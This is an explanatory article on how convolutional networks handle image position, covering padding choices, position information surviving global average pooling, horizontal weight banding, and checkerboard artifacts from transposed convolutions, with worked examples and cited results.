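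Changing the padding of a trained network is risky. When Liu and colleagues switched ResNet-50 from zero padding to partial convolution without retraining, its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 59.8%. The opposite switch lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. They suggest that weights trained with zero padding become sensitive to the size of values near the border, which partial convolution rescales at every layer. Switching the traffic-light detector to symmetric padding seemed to do less harm, at least in the test that moved a light around the picture. Alsallakh and colleagues don't report the detector's overall precision before retraining, so the switch may have done harm elsewhere.

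Two other remedies keep the zeros but make the kernels more symmetric. One is to blur the maps slightly before shrinking them. Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that this works because it softens the contrast between the zeros and the map. The other is a redesigned pooling layer, which Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues present in *Mind the Pool*. They found that a network's accuracy can drop markedly at image sizes that don't suit its downsampling layers.

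Padding errors in physical simulations sometimes need a more specific solution. *Physics-based machine learning for mantle convection simulations* describes a 2025 model of hot rock moving inside a planet. Both zero and replicate padding caused errors at the edges, which produced artificial bubbles of hot material that rose and destabilised the simulation. Separate learned filters for the edges and corners replaced the padding.

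### Speed and current practice

Zero padding is usually the fastest option. *Mind the Pad* reports a speed advantage of up to 50% over other methods in training and use. Partial convolution slowed Liu and colleagues' networks by only 3% to 4% once they had stored the scaling factors. In the image-sharpening network of *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing*, replicate padding was about 10% slower than zero padding. The forms of predicted padding were 25% to 72% slower than zero padding and reduced error by less than 1%.

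That network processed satellite images in tiles, so a simpler remedy was to discard a 20-pixel-wide frame from each output tile. The choice of padding then no longer affected the error, and the seams between tiles disappeared. Discarding the frame reduced the speed with zero padding by about a quarter, and it works only when neighbouring tiles can supply the discarded pixels.

No survey seems to have counted how often current convolutional models use each type of padding, but recent papers consistently describe zero padding as the norm. Kamb and Ganguli wrote in 2024 that circular padding is not typical in practice, and *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* still called zero padding the most common choice in 2026. According to the 2025 satellite study, PyTorch has an optimised routine only for zero padding.

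Changing the image size to 225 avoids the slower paddings but still adds computation, for a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point. The feature maps have about 2% more positions after the first halving layer and 31% more after the last.

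## Does global pooling erase position?

Border effects may still matter to a classifier that uses global average pooling, because position can survive the averaging. The layer that names the object receives only one mean per unit. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict an object's location from such a list of means, and it made no errors. They attribute this to location affecting which channels are active, since averaging preserves those differences.

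### How averages can preserve a location

Suppose each of the last feature maps is a single row of four positions, and an object is at either the left or the right end. Unit A responds with 8 when the object is at the left end and 4 when it is at the right. Unit B does the opposite.

| Object | Unit A's map | Unit B's map | Mean of A | Mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 0 0 0 | 4 0 0 0 | 2 | 1 |
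| Right | 0 0 0 4 | 0 0 0 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Left, but fainter | 4 0 0 0 | 2 0 0 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The next layer can subtract B's mean from A's. The result is positive when the object is on the left and negative when it is on the right. Unit A alone would not be enough, because its mean is 1 for both the normal object on the right and the faint one on the left.

Perfectly equivariant units would have the same means at both ends. Pooling discards where a response occurs, but it doesn't remove any effect that position has already had on the response's strength. Padding and lost responses at the border can cause such effects in earlier layers.

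Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, spells out the algebra for classifiers that apply one linear layer after pooling. If h₁ to h_N are the lists of activations at the N positions, w is the list of weights for a class and b is its bias, then

w · (mean of the hᵢ) + b = mean of (w · hᵢ + b)

The score for the whole image is therefore the average of the scores the same layer would give at each position. In the example, the score for "left" at the object's position is 8 − 4 = 4 or 4 − 8 = −4, and averaging over four positions gives 1 or −1.

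Karjauv computed these local scores for several pretrained classifiers. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, 58% of the positions that overlapped the labelled object gave the correct class, compared with 34% in ResNet-50. A map of local scores shows roughly where the object is, but averaging the scores loses that information unless the object's scores depend on where it is.

### Reading location from pooled features

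Islam and colleagues placed small pictures from the CIFAR-10 object dataset in one cell of an otherwise black grid. They trained a ResNet-18 to report which cell held the picture. Its last convolutional layer had one unit for each cell, and the mean of that unit's map was the cell's score.

In a second version, they randomly shuffled the pooled channels before a final linear layer. The shuffle presumably changed from image to image, since the layer could learn to undo a fixed shuffle. They also trained both versions to name the object instead of its location. The table gives the accuracies with zero padding.

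| Grid | Location, by guessing | Location, normal | Location, shuffled | Object, normal | Object, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 11% | 100% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| 5 × 5 | 4% | 100% | 37.8% | 82.4% | 72.2% |
| 7 × 7 | 2% | 100% | 21.4% | 82.1% | 69.9% |

With reflect and replicate padding, the normal network again scored 100% on location, and shuffling lowered the score by similar amounts. The perfect scores show that pooled features can encode location. Islam and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that position depends on the order of the channels, while the object's class largely does not.

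Shuffling makes the pairs (2, 1) and (1, 2) from the example indistinguishable, but it leaves their total unchanged. A network trained with shuffling can therefore encode its answer in the total, with 1 for the first label, 2 for the second and so on. This gets harder with more labels, which may be why accuracy on location fell so steeply between 9 cells and 49. The object task had ten labels on every grid, so the two tasks had nearly the same number on the 3 × 3 grid. There, the shuffled network did better on location than on objects, although its accuracy fell further below the normal network's on location. Islam and colleagues also trained the location networks for only 20 epochs, compared with 100 for the object networks.

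The object results show that a network can learn to classify ten kinds of object without relying on channel order, but not that ordinary classifiers work this way. An ordinary classifier has a separate weight for each class and channel, so shuffling the channels after training would disrupt its object classifications too.

A network trained to report location is also a special case. Islam and colleagues therefore froze two ResNet-18 networks, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs and the other to label pixels, and trained only a linear read-out of location. The read-out could recover location from both networks' pooled features, but the pictures were still placed on a black canvas, unlike ordinary photographs.

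Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used more realistic images in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*. They rendered 1.3 million scenes, each showing an object from one of 117 categories in front of a random background. Some of their networks learned to estimate the object's coordinates, even though a global average pooling layer came before the output.

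In ResNet-18 classifiers, training on objects in varied positions made position easier to read from the middle layers but harder to read after pooling, compared with training on objects that were always in the centre. So pooling alone does not determine how much position information survives. When position varied and was irrelevant to the label, training removed some of the information that would otherwise have passed through pooling.

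### Ranking the position channels

To find the units that encode position, Islam and colleagues compared each image with its mirror image. If z_j is the mean of unit j's feature map, the unit's score is

score(j) = average over images of |z_j(image) − z_j(mirror image)|

Units A and B in the example would each score 1, and a unit with the same mean in both images would score 0. The researchers used photographs from the Cityscapes dataset to score the 2,048 units in one layer of DeepLabv3, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene.

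Mirroring an image reverses the direction of its edges as well as changing their position. The Prewitt kernel, which detects dark-to-bright edges, gave 0 15 15 on the example image in the first section, a mean of 10. On the mirror image, it gives −15 −15 0, which a ReLU turns into zeros. The unit encodes the edge's direction, so its mean would be 10 wherever the dark-to-bright edge lay.

Photographs contain many clues to whether they have been mirrored. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Chirality*, trained a ResNet-50 with global average pooling to tell mirrored photographs of people from the originals. It was right 92% of the time when they resized the photographs, partly because of compression traces near the corners. With random crops, it was still right 80% of the time, helped by clues such as text and which side of a shirt has the buttons.

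Islam and colleagues anticipated the objection about lopsided kernels and repeated the ranking with a copy of the network whose kernels they had mirrored. One check compared the original network's activations with the copy's on the same image. But a mirrored kernel gives the same mean on an image as the original kernel gives on the mirror image. In the edge example, both give 0. This check therefore computes the same score again, apart from small differences caused by uneven padding. The other check passed the image and its mirror image through the mirrored copy, which only swaps the two means and leaves their absolute difference unchanged. We should expect the three rankings to be similar even if the objection is right, so their similarity doesn't answer it.

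The ranking has two further weaknesses. It misses units that encode only height, because mirroring an image from left to right leaves everything at the same height. It also favours units with large activations. A unit whose mean falls from 100 to 90 scores 10, while one whose mean falls from 2 to 1 scores 1, although its response has halved.

### Silencing the position channels

Islam and colleagues then set the highest-ranked units to zero, without retraining, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from zeroing random units. The table gives DeepLabv3's pixel-labelling score, which measures how much the predicted and true regions overlap.

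| Units silenced | Highest-ranked units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 100 | 71.9% | 73.4% |
| 500 | 64.7% | 70.5% |

Silencing the highest-ranked units did more harm than silencing random ones in the left, central and right parts of the image. Results were visibly worse for small, thin objects near the left and right edges. Three pedestrian detectors showed similar but mostly smaller differences. In one of them, Faster R-CNN, silencing the 100 highest-ranked units raised the overall error from 30.3 to 34.4, while silencing 100 random units raised it to 31.9. In another, CSP, the error rose from 37.6 to 38.8 with the highest-ranked units silenced and to 38.1 with random ones.

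The networks clearly depended more on the selected units than on random ones, but this may not be because the units encode position. The ranking favours large activations, so silencing the top units probably removes more signal of every kind than silencing random ones. The random control for padding-aware neurons has the same weakness. DeepLabv3 labels pixels from a full grid of activations, so the damage is only weak evidence of what a classifier can learn from averages.

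Silencing channels may not remove the position signal either. *What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) reports that zeroing the four most position-dependent channels in DINOv2, a vision transformer, lowered the score of a location read-out only from 0.86 to 0.84.

A second ranking gives better evidence. Islam and colleagues selected street scenes with pedestrians only in the left half and averaged each unit's signed difference, z_j(image) − z_j(mirror image). A high value means the unit is more active when the pedestrians are on the left. They ranked units for the right side in the same way. Silencing the top ten "left" units lowered the score in the left half of the image by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for the top ten "right" units. The gap grew as they silenced more units, and silencing "right" units had the corresponding effect on the right half. Each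 group mainly affected its own side, which large activations alone would not explain.

Islam and colleagues present this as a possible attack on driving systems, in which an attacker impairs recognition in one part of the view and affects the rest less. Their version requires the attacker to control the network's internal activations.

### Position as knowledge about scenes

A unit can prefer the left side because it has learned what images tend to show there, without using information from the border. In a photograph taken along a street, the rooflines on the left slope down towards the centre, and those on the right slope the other way. A unit that detects one of these slopes would be more active on one side even in a network with no border signal. It would also score highly in a mirror test, because mirroring reverses the slope.

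Height is even more informative. In *Cars Can't Fly up in the Sky*, Choi, Kim and Choo (2020) counted the labelled pixels in Cityscapes. Road covers 87.9% of the bottom third of the images and 0.006% of the top third, while buildings cover 0.1% of the bottom third and 47.8% of the top. Knowing which third a pixel lies in reduces the entropy of its category from 1.84 to 1.26. When they added a module that scales each channel according to height, several networks labelled street scenes more accurately.

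A unit that encodes height could help a network recognise road and sky, even if its signal originates in zero padding. The padding would provide the position signal, and training would link it to what usually appears at that height. A pure left-right signal is less likely to be useful, because many ImageNet classifiers train on randomly mirrored photographs, which makes any object equally likely to appear on either side. Distance from the nearest side could still be useful, since photographers often centre their subjects. The mirror-based ranking can't show how much the units have learned about scenes, because it leaves out height, and the layout of street scenes is most predictable from top to bottom.

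### Shift consistency and newer networks

Islam and colleagues also used their finding to make classifiers less sensitive to shifts. They trained a ResNet-18 on two crops of each image and penalized differences between the crops' pooled features. The table compares this method with BlurPool, which blurs feature maps before shrinking them. Consistency is the share of images that keep the same predicted class after random shifts of up to eight pixels.

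| Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 consistency | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 70.1% | 69.7% | 89.5% |
| Penalty on pooled features | 72.6% | 85.6% | 70.1% | 90.2% |
| BlurPool | 72.4% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 90.5% |

The gain was large on CIFAR-100, which has small images, but slight on ImageNet. It doesn't show that position coding caused the original inconsistency, because the penalty discourages every difference between the crops, including those caused by how an object lines up with the pooling grid.

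Nobody seems to have repeated the shuffling and silencing experiments on newer convolutional networks, but several studies have tested how such networks respond to shifts. *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* (2022) compared designs under shifts of up to 64 pixels and found that those built on convolution gave more consistent predictions than one in which every position attends to every other.

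In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a slight turn of the camera by moving the crop window over a larger photograph. They checked whether the predicted class stayed the same and whether the network's feature vector kept the same nearest neighbour among 1,300 images of the same class. The last network in the table, AFC, gives identical outputs after circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other.

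| Network | Same neighbour, 1-pixel shift | Same neighbour, 9 pixels | Same class, 1 pixel | Same class, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 63.4% | 94.5% | 91.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 83.1% | 70.9% | 96.1% | 92.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 86.3% | 77.4% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| AFC | 96.5% | 87.8% | 99.1% | 96.6% |

The ConvNeXt networks were steadier than ResNet-50, but a one-pixel shift still changed the nearest neighbour in 14% to 17% of cases. A shift that small barely changes an object's position, so alignment with the network's strides is a more likely cause. AFC's much better result fits this explanation, since its design removes the alignment problem. Its decline at nine pixels must come from the edges of the crop, where the shift changes both the picture content and what lies next to the padding. Training a location read-out on ConvNeXt's pooled features would test more directly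 how much position information they retain.

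## Why do the last-layer weights form horizontal bands?

If a classifier ends in global average pooling, the layout of an image can affect its output only through how strongly the units in the last convolutional layer respond. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov and colleagues suggest that this restriction explains why the weights of many units in that layer form horizontal stripes.

### From hundreds of weights to three colours

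A unit in the last 3 × 3 layer of ResNet-50 receives 512 feature maps, so it has 512 weights at each of its kernel's nine positions. Researchers can display a first-layer kernel as a small colour picture because it has only three input channels, but deeper kernels have too many. A companion article, *Visualizing Weights* (2021), recommends using non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to reduce the weights at each position to three numbers.

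NMF finds a few fixed combinations of channels, called factors, that can be added in different amounts to approximate the weights at every position. Suppose a kernel is one column of three positions with four input channels, and NMF finds the factors (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2).

| Kernel position | Weights for the four channels | Amount of factor 1 | Amount of factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6 3 0 0 | 3 | 0 |
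| Middle | 0 0 2 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 2 1 1 2 | 1 | 1 |

Two numbers replace four weights at each position. With three factors, the amounts set the brightness of red, green and blue in one square of the picture. If factor 1 is red and factor 2 is green, the top square is bright red, the middle one is green and the bottom one is dark yellow. A wider kernel with the same weights in every column would appear as horizontal stripes, with a single colour in each row.

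Ordinary NMF doesn't allow negative numbers, but weights can be negative. *Visualizing Weights* uses a "one-sided" version, which presumably lifts the restriction for either the factors or the amounts. Which factor is red is arbitrary, so Petrov and colleagues used a rule of thumb to keep the colours consistent across units.

The bands show that a unit weights its inputs differently from row to row, but not what those inputs detect. A factor can also mix channels with opposite meanings. *Visualizing Weights* describes a unit that detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture, where one factor contains the detectors for both directions of change. Three factors may also miss much of what the weights contain. Petrov and colleagues judged the bands mainly by eye, although an appendix sorts the weights from their experiments into types.

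### Where the bands appear

Petrov and colleagues show bands in the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG19. The middle band is sometimes heavier at its centre. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has no bands, but the weights of the fully connected layer after it vary strongly with height in the image. AlexNet therefore also treats the top and bottom of a picture differently, just one layer later.

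Petrov and colleagues attribute the difference to pooling, stating that AlexNet has none before its fully connected layers. But the standard AlexNet and VGG19 both have a max pooling layer there, followed by fully connected layers that retain information about position. Global average pooling became common only after the VGG networks, as *Wise-SrNet* (2021) notes. The two networks therefore end with the same kinds of layers but only one has bands, so comparing them gives weak evidence about pooling.

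The bands stand out only when many units appear side by side, and no single weight is unusual. Petrov and colleagues call this a structural phenomenon, meaning a pattern at the scale of a whole layer. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) contrasts this with a motif, a small pattern that recurs within a network.

*Branch Specialization* (2021) describes another structural phenomenon, in which similar units gather in the same branch when a network's layers split into parallel branches. In one layer of InceptionV1, all 30 curve-related units are in a branch that holds only 96 of the layer's 480 units. The weights of unbranched networks contain a similar grouping, so the branches may only reveal an organisation that training produces anyway. Petrov and colleagues had to change the architecture and retrain to find out whether pooling creates the bands.

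### Changing the images and the pooling

They built a simplified network with six groups of convolutions, separated by layers that pool small windows. Global average pooling reduced the final 7 × 7 maps to 512 means, and a fully connected layer turned these into 1,001 class scores. After training for 90 passes through 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, the network reliably had bands in its last convolutional layer, 5b, and usually had them in the two layers before it.

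To rule out a bug or a numerical problem, Petrov and colleagues first rotated all the images by 90 degrees, and the bands turned vertical. The bands would have stayed horizontal if they were caused by code or layer arithmetic that treats rows and columns differently, so their direction must come from the images.

Next, they removed global average pooling, so that the fully connected layer received all 49 positions of each map, and the bands disappeared. The change also multiplied the number of weights in that layer by 49, from about half a million to 25 million, and the network overfitted. Petrov and colleagues call this "pretty strong evidence" that heavy pooling after the last convolutions causes banding. The overfitting leaves some doubt, because the convolutional layers may learn differently when the next layer can memorise the training images.

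A third version averaged each row of the final maps but kept the seven rows separate. This preserved vertical position but not horizontal position, and gave the fully connected layer seven times its original number of weights. The bands disappeared from 5b, but the layer before it, 5a, had clear bands much like those normally found in 5b.

Petrov and colleagues found this surprising. If the bands existed only to preserve vertical information through the final pooling, the third version wouldn't need them anywhere. It is also unclear whether the bands moved, because the original network usually had bands in 5a too. The change may have removed only the bands in 5b. Those in 5a might instead be a response to the earlier pooling layers, which also discard some position information. Averaging each column instead of each row would be a useful comparison, since the final pooling would then discard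 only vertical position and the bands should stay in 5b.

The bands remained after several other changes to the simplified network. Petrov and colleagues then trained three common networks from scratch to repeat the two clearest interventions, rotation and the removal of pooling.

| Network | Ordinary training | Images rotated by 90 degrees | Pooling before the fully connected layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
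| Simplified network | Horizontal bands | Vertical bands | No bands |
| InceptionV1 | Horizontal bands | Vertical bands | No bands |
| ResNet-50 | Horizontal bands | Vertical bands | No bands |
| VGG19 | Horizontal bands | Vertical bands | Horizontal bands |

Rotating the photographs had the same effect in all four networks, so their influence on the weights is the best-supported result. The evidence that pooling matters is good for three networks but not for VGG19, whose weights looked much the same without the pooling layer.

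It isn't clear which pooling layer Petrov and colleagues removed from VGG19. They write only "pooling operation" in the text, but the figure is labeled global average pooling. If they used the standard VGG19, the bands formed in a network that never had global pooling. If they used a version with global pooling, the bands remained after they removed it. Either way, global average pooling can promote banding but isn't necessary for it.

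### How a band could preserve the layout

Petrov and colleagues hypothesize that banding is a learned way to preserve spatial information that pooling would otherwise lose. For example, feature A, perhaps a car window, and feature B, perhaps a wheel, might each appear once in a column of five positions, with A above B in one image and below it in another. Each feature's map has a mean of 0.2 in both images, so the two images would be identical after averaging.

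We now add a unit whose kernel is three rows high, with a weight of 1 for A in the top row, 1 for B in the bottom row, and zeros elsewhere. Its bias is −1, and a ReLU follows. The unit can therefore respond only where A is one position above the kernel's centre and B is one position below it.

| Column from top to bottom | Sums before the bias | Mean of the sums | Output after bias and ReLU | Mean of the output |
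|---|---|---|---|---|
| – A – B – | 0 0 2 0 0 | 0.4 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0.2 |
| – B – A – | 1 0 0 0 1 | 0.4 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

The mean of the output is 0.2 when A is above B and 0 when B is above A, so the difference survives pooling. The threshold is essential. Without it, the mean depends only on each feature's total weight, regardless of the row:

mean of the sums = (total weight for A) × (mean of A) + (total weight for B) × (mean of B)

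Here the formula gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 for both images. It holds as long as no responses fall outside the output. So bands can preserve the layout only when combined with a step like the ReLU, which lets a sum of 2 through but stops a sum of 1.

The unit's mean is also 0.2 if A and B both move up or down by one position. The mean therefore depends on which feature is higher, but not on how high either is in the image. Petrov and colleagues likewise describe the bands as encoding relative vertical position. In a real network, a kernel can cover much of the image. InceptionV1's last 5 × 5 kernels cover five of the seven rows in the final maps, so "A above B" could mean sky above ground. These kernels also overlap the padded zeros in four of their seven vertical positions. A unit could use that overlap to also detect absolute height, but nobody seems to have looked for this in banded layers.

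Some units detect one thing above another, such as a car detector in InceptionV1 that *Visualizing Weights* shows responding to windows above wheels. This makes the mechanism plausible, but the example comes from a demonstration of how to read weights, not from a study of banding.

### Why the stripes run sideways

The weights vary from top to bottom but hardly at all from left to right. This is likely because gravity gives photographs a fixed vertical order, while a mirrored photograph usually looks as natural as the original. Training on randomly mirrored images makes the two sides even more alike.

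Other units in InceptionV1 show the same difference between the horizontal and vertical directions. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that early layers contain many rotated copies of the same detector, such as curves at different angles. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs become common. For example, one unit detects dog heads facing left, another detects dog heads facing right, and a later unit combines the two to respond to either. Banded kernels would continue this trend by discarding left-right differences altogether.

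A kernel whose rows are uniform is unchanged when mirrored. *Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks* (2018) shows that if every kernel in a network has this symmetry, and the network uses a stride of 1, no padding and global pooling at the end, it gives exactly the same class probabilities for an image and its mirror image. Ordinary classifiers have bands only in their last few layers, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

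Uniform rows discard horizontal alignment as well as the difference between left and right. A kernel that detects A in its top row and B in its bottom row responds equally whether A is directly above B or off to one side. This may be a small loss for naming the main object in a photograph, but it could matter more in a task that depends on exact arrangement. The hypothesis predicts weaker bands in networks trained on images with no natural "up", such as microscope slides or views from straight above. Training on such images would extend the rotation experiment, which changed the direction of the informative axis but didn't remove it.

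### Does the classifier use the bands?

Petrov and colleagues conclude from the rotation experiment that the bands encode useful information. The experiment shows that the bands depend on the images, but they could do so without helping the classifier. Petrov and colleagues didn't report what happens to accuracy when a network keeps its pooling but loses its bands.

Bands might also be a side effect of how pooling affects training. With global average pooling, every position in a final feature map has the same influence on the class scores, so training adjusts each kernel weight according to an average over all positions. On average, the areas to the left and right of a feature look alike, but the areas above and below it differ. The weights could come to reflect this layout even if the network would classify equally well with the weights spread evenly over all rows. A fully connected layer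 treats each position differently, which could disrupt the averaging and prevent the bands.

This explanation fits the rotation experiment and the removal of pooling as well as the original hypothesis does. To compare the two, one could train one network whose last-layer weights cannot vary from row to row and another whose last-layer weights cannot vary from column to column. If vertical layout is useful, the first network should do clearly worse. Averaging each last-layer kernel over its rows after training would also erase the bands, but accuracy might fall simply because the weights had changed so much. Training with the restrictions is a fairer test because both networks can adapt to them.

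Petrov and colleagues say it is unclear whether banding is good or bad, and they make no recommendation about network design. If spatial information could reach the classifier more efficiently, the last units might be free to encode other relationships between features. Petrov and colleagues do regard banding as a consistent link between a design choice and the resulting weights.

### Later studies of trained kernels

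Nobody seems to have independently replicated the banding experiments by 2026. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in reverse-engineering networks, says that very few people worked on the questions that this research on image classifiers raised. Most of the field moved to language models. Olah still names banding as a particularly interesting large-scale structure, but says that similar structures are harder to find in language models because they store many features in overlapping sets of units.

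Several broader studies of trained kernels are indirectly relevant. *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) collected more than 1.4 billion 3 × 3 kernels from 647 trained networks, counting the weights for each input channel as a separate kernel. The kernels in the last tenth of a network's depth differed most from those elsewhere. Kernel diversity, measured by how evenly the variation among kernels is spread over nine basic patterns, fell from an average of 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones.

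Banding would produce such a drop. If every kernel had uniform rows, all of them could be built from the same three patterns, one for each row, and the measure could be at most log₁₀ 3 (about 0.48), compared with log₁₀ 9 (about 0.95) for unrestricted kernels. But any other kind of similarity between kernels would lower it too, and late layers also contain many kernels that are close to zero. Gavrikov and Keuper cite the banding article but don't test for bands. Comparing the variation in weights between rows with the variation within rows would be an easy, direct test using their public collection.

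Newer designs such as ConvNeXt and ConvMixer would need a different test. Their depthwise kernels each cover only one feature map, so no single kernel can combine A in one row with B in another. The network could still compare them if one kernel shifted A's map down by a position, another shifted B's map up, and a 1 × 1 layer added the results and applied a threshold. Banding would then appear as groups of kernels that shift maps up or down.

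Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, found a regular pattern in how the weights within such kernels vary together. It is concentrated at the centre of the kernel in early layers and more spread out in later ones. The pattern was similar enough across networks that kernels drawn at random from it initialised new networks better than standard random weights did. As part of this pattern, the variance of the weights rose steadily with depth, but this trend did not hold towards the last layer. The last layer might have a special structure, or its weights might be less organised.

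Some depthwise kernels favour one direction. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) examines eight kernel shapes extracted from networks of this type. One of them responds with 1.556 to values that rise steadily along the vertical axis, but only −0.079 when they rise along the horizontal axis. This kernel measures vertical change within a single map, which is simpler than comparing the heights of two features. The eight shapes are also not specific to the last layer.

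A layer full of horizontal bands could still produce the symmetric kernel averages that Alsallakh and colleagues reported in 2025. A striped kernel changes when rotated by 90 degrees, but they averaged over all input channels and all units in a layer, which can hide the stripes. Suppose a kernel has uniform rows of equal weight, with channel A in the top row, channel C in the middle row and channel B in the bottom row. Averaging over the three channels gives a flat block, which has a perfect symmetry score of 1.

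## Why do upsampling layers produce checkerboard patterns?

Many image generators start from a small grid of values and enlarge it in several upsampling steps, often with transposed convolutions. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* showed that these layers can add up more values at some pixels than at others, which leaves a fine checkerboard pattern in the image.

### Uneven overlap

Suppose a transposed convolution has the kernel (1, 1, 1), a stride of 2 and an input of four ones. Its four copies of the kernel cover positions 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 and 7–9, so each shares one position with the next. The output is

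1 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 1

even though the input was uniform. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical counts multiply. Away from the edges, the rows alternate between 1 2 1 2 and 2 4 2 4, so some pixels receive four times as much as others.

The counts are uneven whenever the kernel size is not divisible by the stride. The table shows the effect of four kernels with a stride of 2.

| Kernel | Output for four ones | Counts in two dimensions, away from the edges |
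|---|---|---|
| Two ones | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 everywhere |
| Three ones | 1 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 1 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| Four ones | 1 1 2 2 2 2 2 2 1 1 | 4 everywhere |
| Five ones | 1 1 2 2 3 2 3 2 2 1 1 | 4, 6 and 9 |

Generators usually contain several upsampling layers, and each can add its own grid. If two layers each double the resolution, the second stretches a two-pixel pattern from the first into a four-pixel one. An ordinary convolution at the end can weaken the pattern. For example, averaging each pair of neighbours turns 1, 2, 1, 2 into a uniform 1.5, but averaging each group of three neighbours still leaves an alternation between 4/3 and 5/3.

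The grid is most visible in strong colours. A layer's bias adds the same constant everywhere, so it can produce an average colour without any grid. The further a colour is from that average, the more the unevenly overlapping kernels have to contribute.

The same counts appear in layers that shrink their input. A three-wide kernel that moves over nine inputs in steps of 2 uses them 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1 times. Alsallakh and colleagues found the matching checkerboard when they counted the paths from each pixel to the output of ResNets, whose downsampling kernels are wider than their stride. VGG-19's 2 × 2 pooling windows don't overlap, but widening them to 3 × 3 also produced a checkerboard. In feature visualization, *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) avoids computing gradients through a diffusion model's decoder, partly because the decoder's convolutions would add more checkerboards.

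### Learned weights and untrained generators

A network learns its kernels, so it could learn to even out the overlap. With the kernel (a, b, c) and a stride of 2, a row of ones produces an output that alternates between a + c and b. The output is uniform only if b = a + c, as in the kernel (1, 2, 1). In two dimensions, a 3 × 3 kernel with this stride produces four kinds of output position, so its weights have to satisfy three such equations. The kernel's slice for every input map has to satisfy them to prevent a grid whatever the maps contain. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* argues that this leaves the network less freedom to learn useful kernels, and that trained networks rarely avoid the pattern completely.

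A kernel size divisible by the stride makes uniform output easier to reach but doesn't guarantee it. With a stride of 2 and a constant input of 1s, the four-wide kernel (a, b, c, d) produces outputs that alternate between a + c and b + d. Equal weights produce no grid, but the weights (1, 2, 1, 2) produce alternating values of 2 and 4. Trained models with this kernel size and stride still show checkerboards, although milder ones.

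The clearest evidence that transposed convolutions can cause the pattern without training images comes from generators with random weights. The article tested generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. After training, a generator with transposed convolutions in its last two layers produced images with grids that repeated every two and every four pixels, while one with a transposed convolution only in its last layer produced just the two-pixel grid. Both generators already produced artifacts before training. A generator that used another upsampling method throughout produced none before or after training.

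The article shows sample images rather than measurements, but the patterns are easy to see and have the spacing expected from the arithmetic. Changing the upsampling method also removed the checkerboards from networks that redraw photographs in the style of a painting, so the patterns can occur without adversarial training.

Training can also produce a checkerboard. When the generator's layers neither favoured nor resisted checkerboards, a discriminator with a stride of 2 in its first layer caused strong two-pixel patterns, while the patterns were very mild with an ordinary first layer. This happens because the generator learns from how each pixel affects the discriminator's score, and uneven overlap in the discriminator gives some pixels more influence than their neighbours. A checkerboard in an image therefore doesn't prove that the generator's upsampling layers caused it.

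### Resizing and sub-pixel convolution

The article recommends enlarging the map first and then applying an ordinary convolution. Nearest-neighbour resizing repeats each value, so four ones become eight. A kernel (a, b, c) then gives a + b + c at every position away from the border, so a uniform area stays uniform whatever the weights. The kernel is applied at every position of the enlarged map, so doubling the height and width takes four times as many multiplications as a transposed convolution with the same kernel size. Zero padding can still mark the border, and the article recommends padding the map separately to avoid this.

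Another option is bilinear resizing, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of nearby values. The article reports difficulties with it, perhaps because it suppresses fine detail too strongly. But *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the transposed convolutions in StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, with bilinear resizing and convolution, and image quality barely changed. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using the features of a trained classifier, rose from 5.62 to 5.68 (lower is better).

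Resizing prevents a grid in uniform areas, but a grid can still appear where brightness changes. Nearest-neighbour resizing turns the row 4 5 6 7 into 4 4 5 5 6 6 7 7. The kernel (−1, 1, 0), which subtracts each value's left neighbour, then gives 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 from the second position on. The smooth change in brightness has become an alternating pattern that later layers can use to tell even positions from odd ones.

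Sub-pixel convolution, also called PixelShuffle, takes less computation because it computes its features before enlarging the map. To double the height and width, it produces four small maps and interleaves their values. In one dimension, doubling the length takes two maps, so 4 4 4 and 6 6 6 become 4 6 4 6 4 6. The method is equivalent to a transposed convolution whose kernel size is divisible by the stride, so it can also produce checkerboard patterns.

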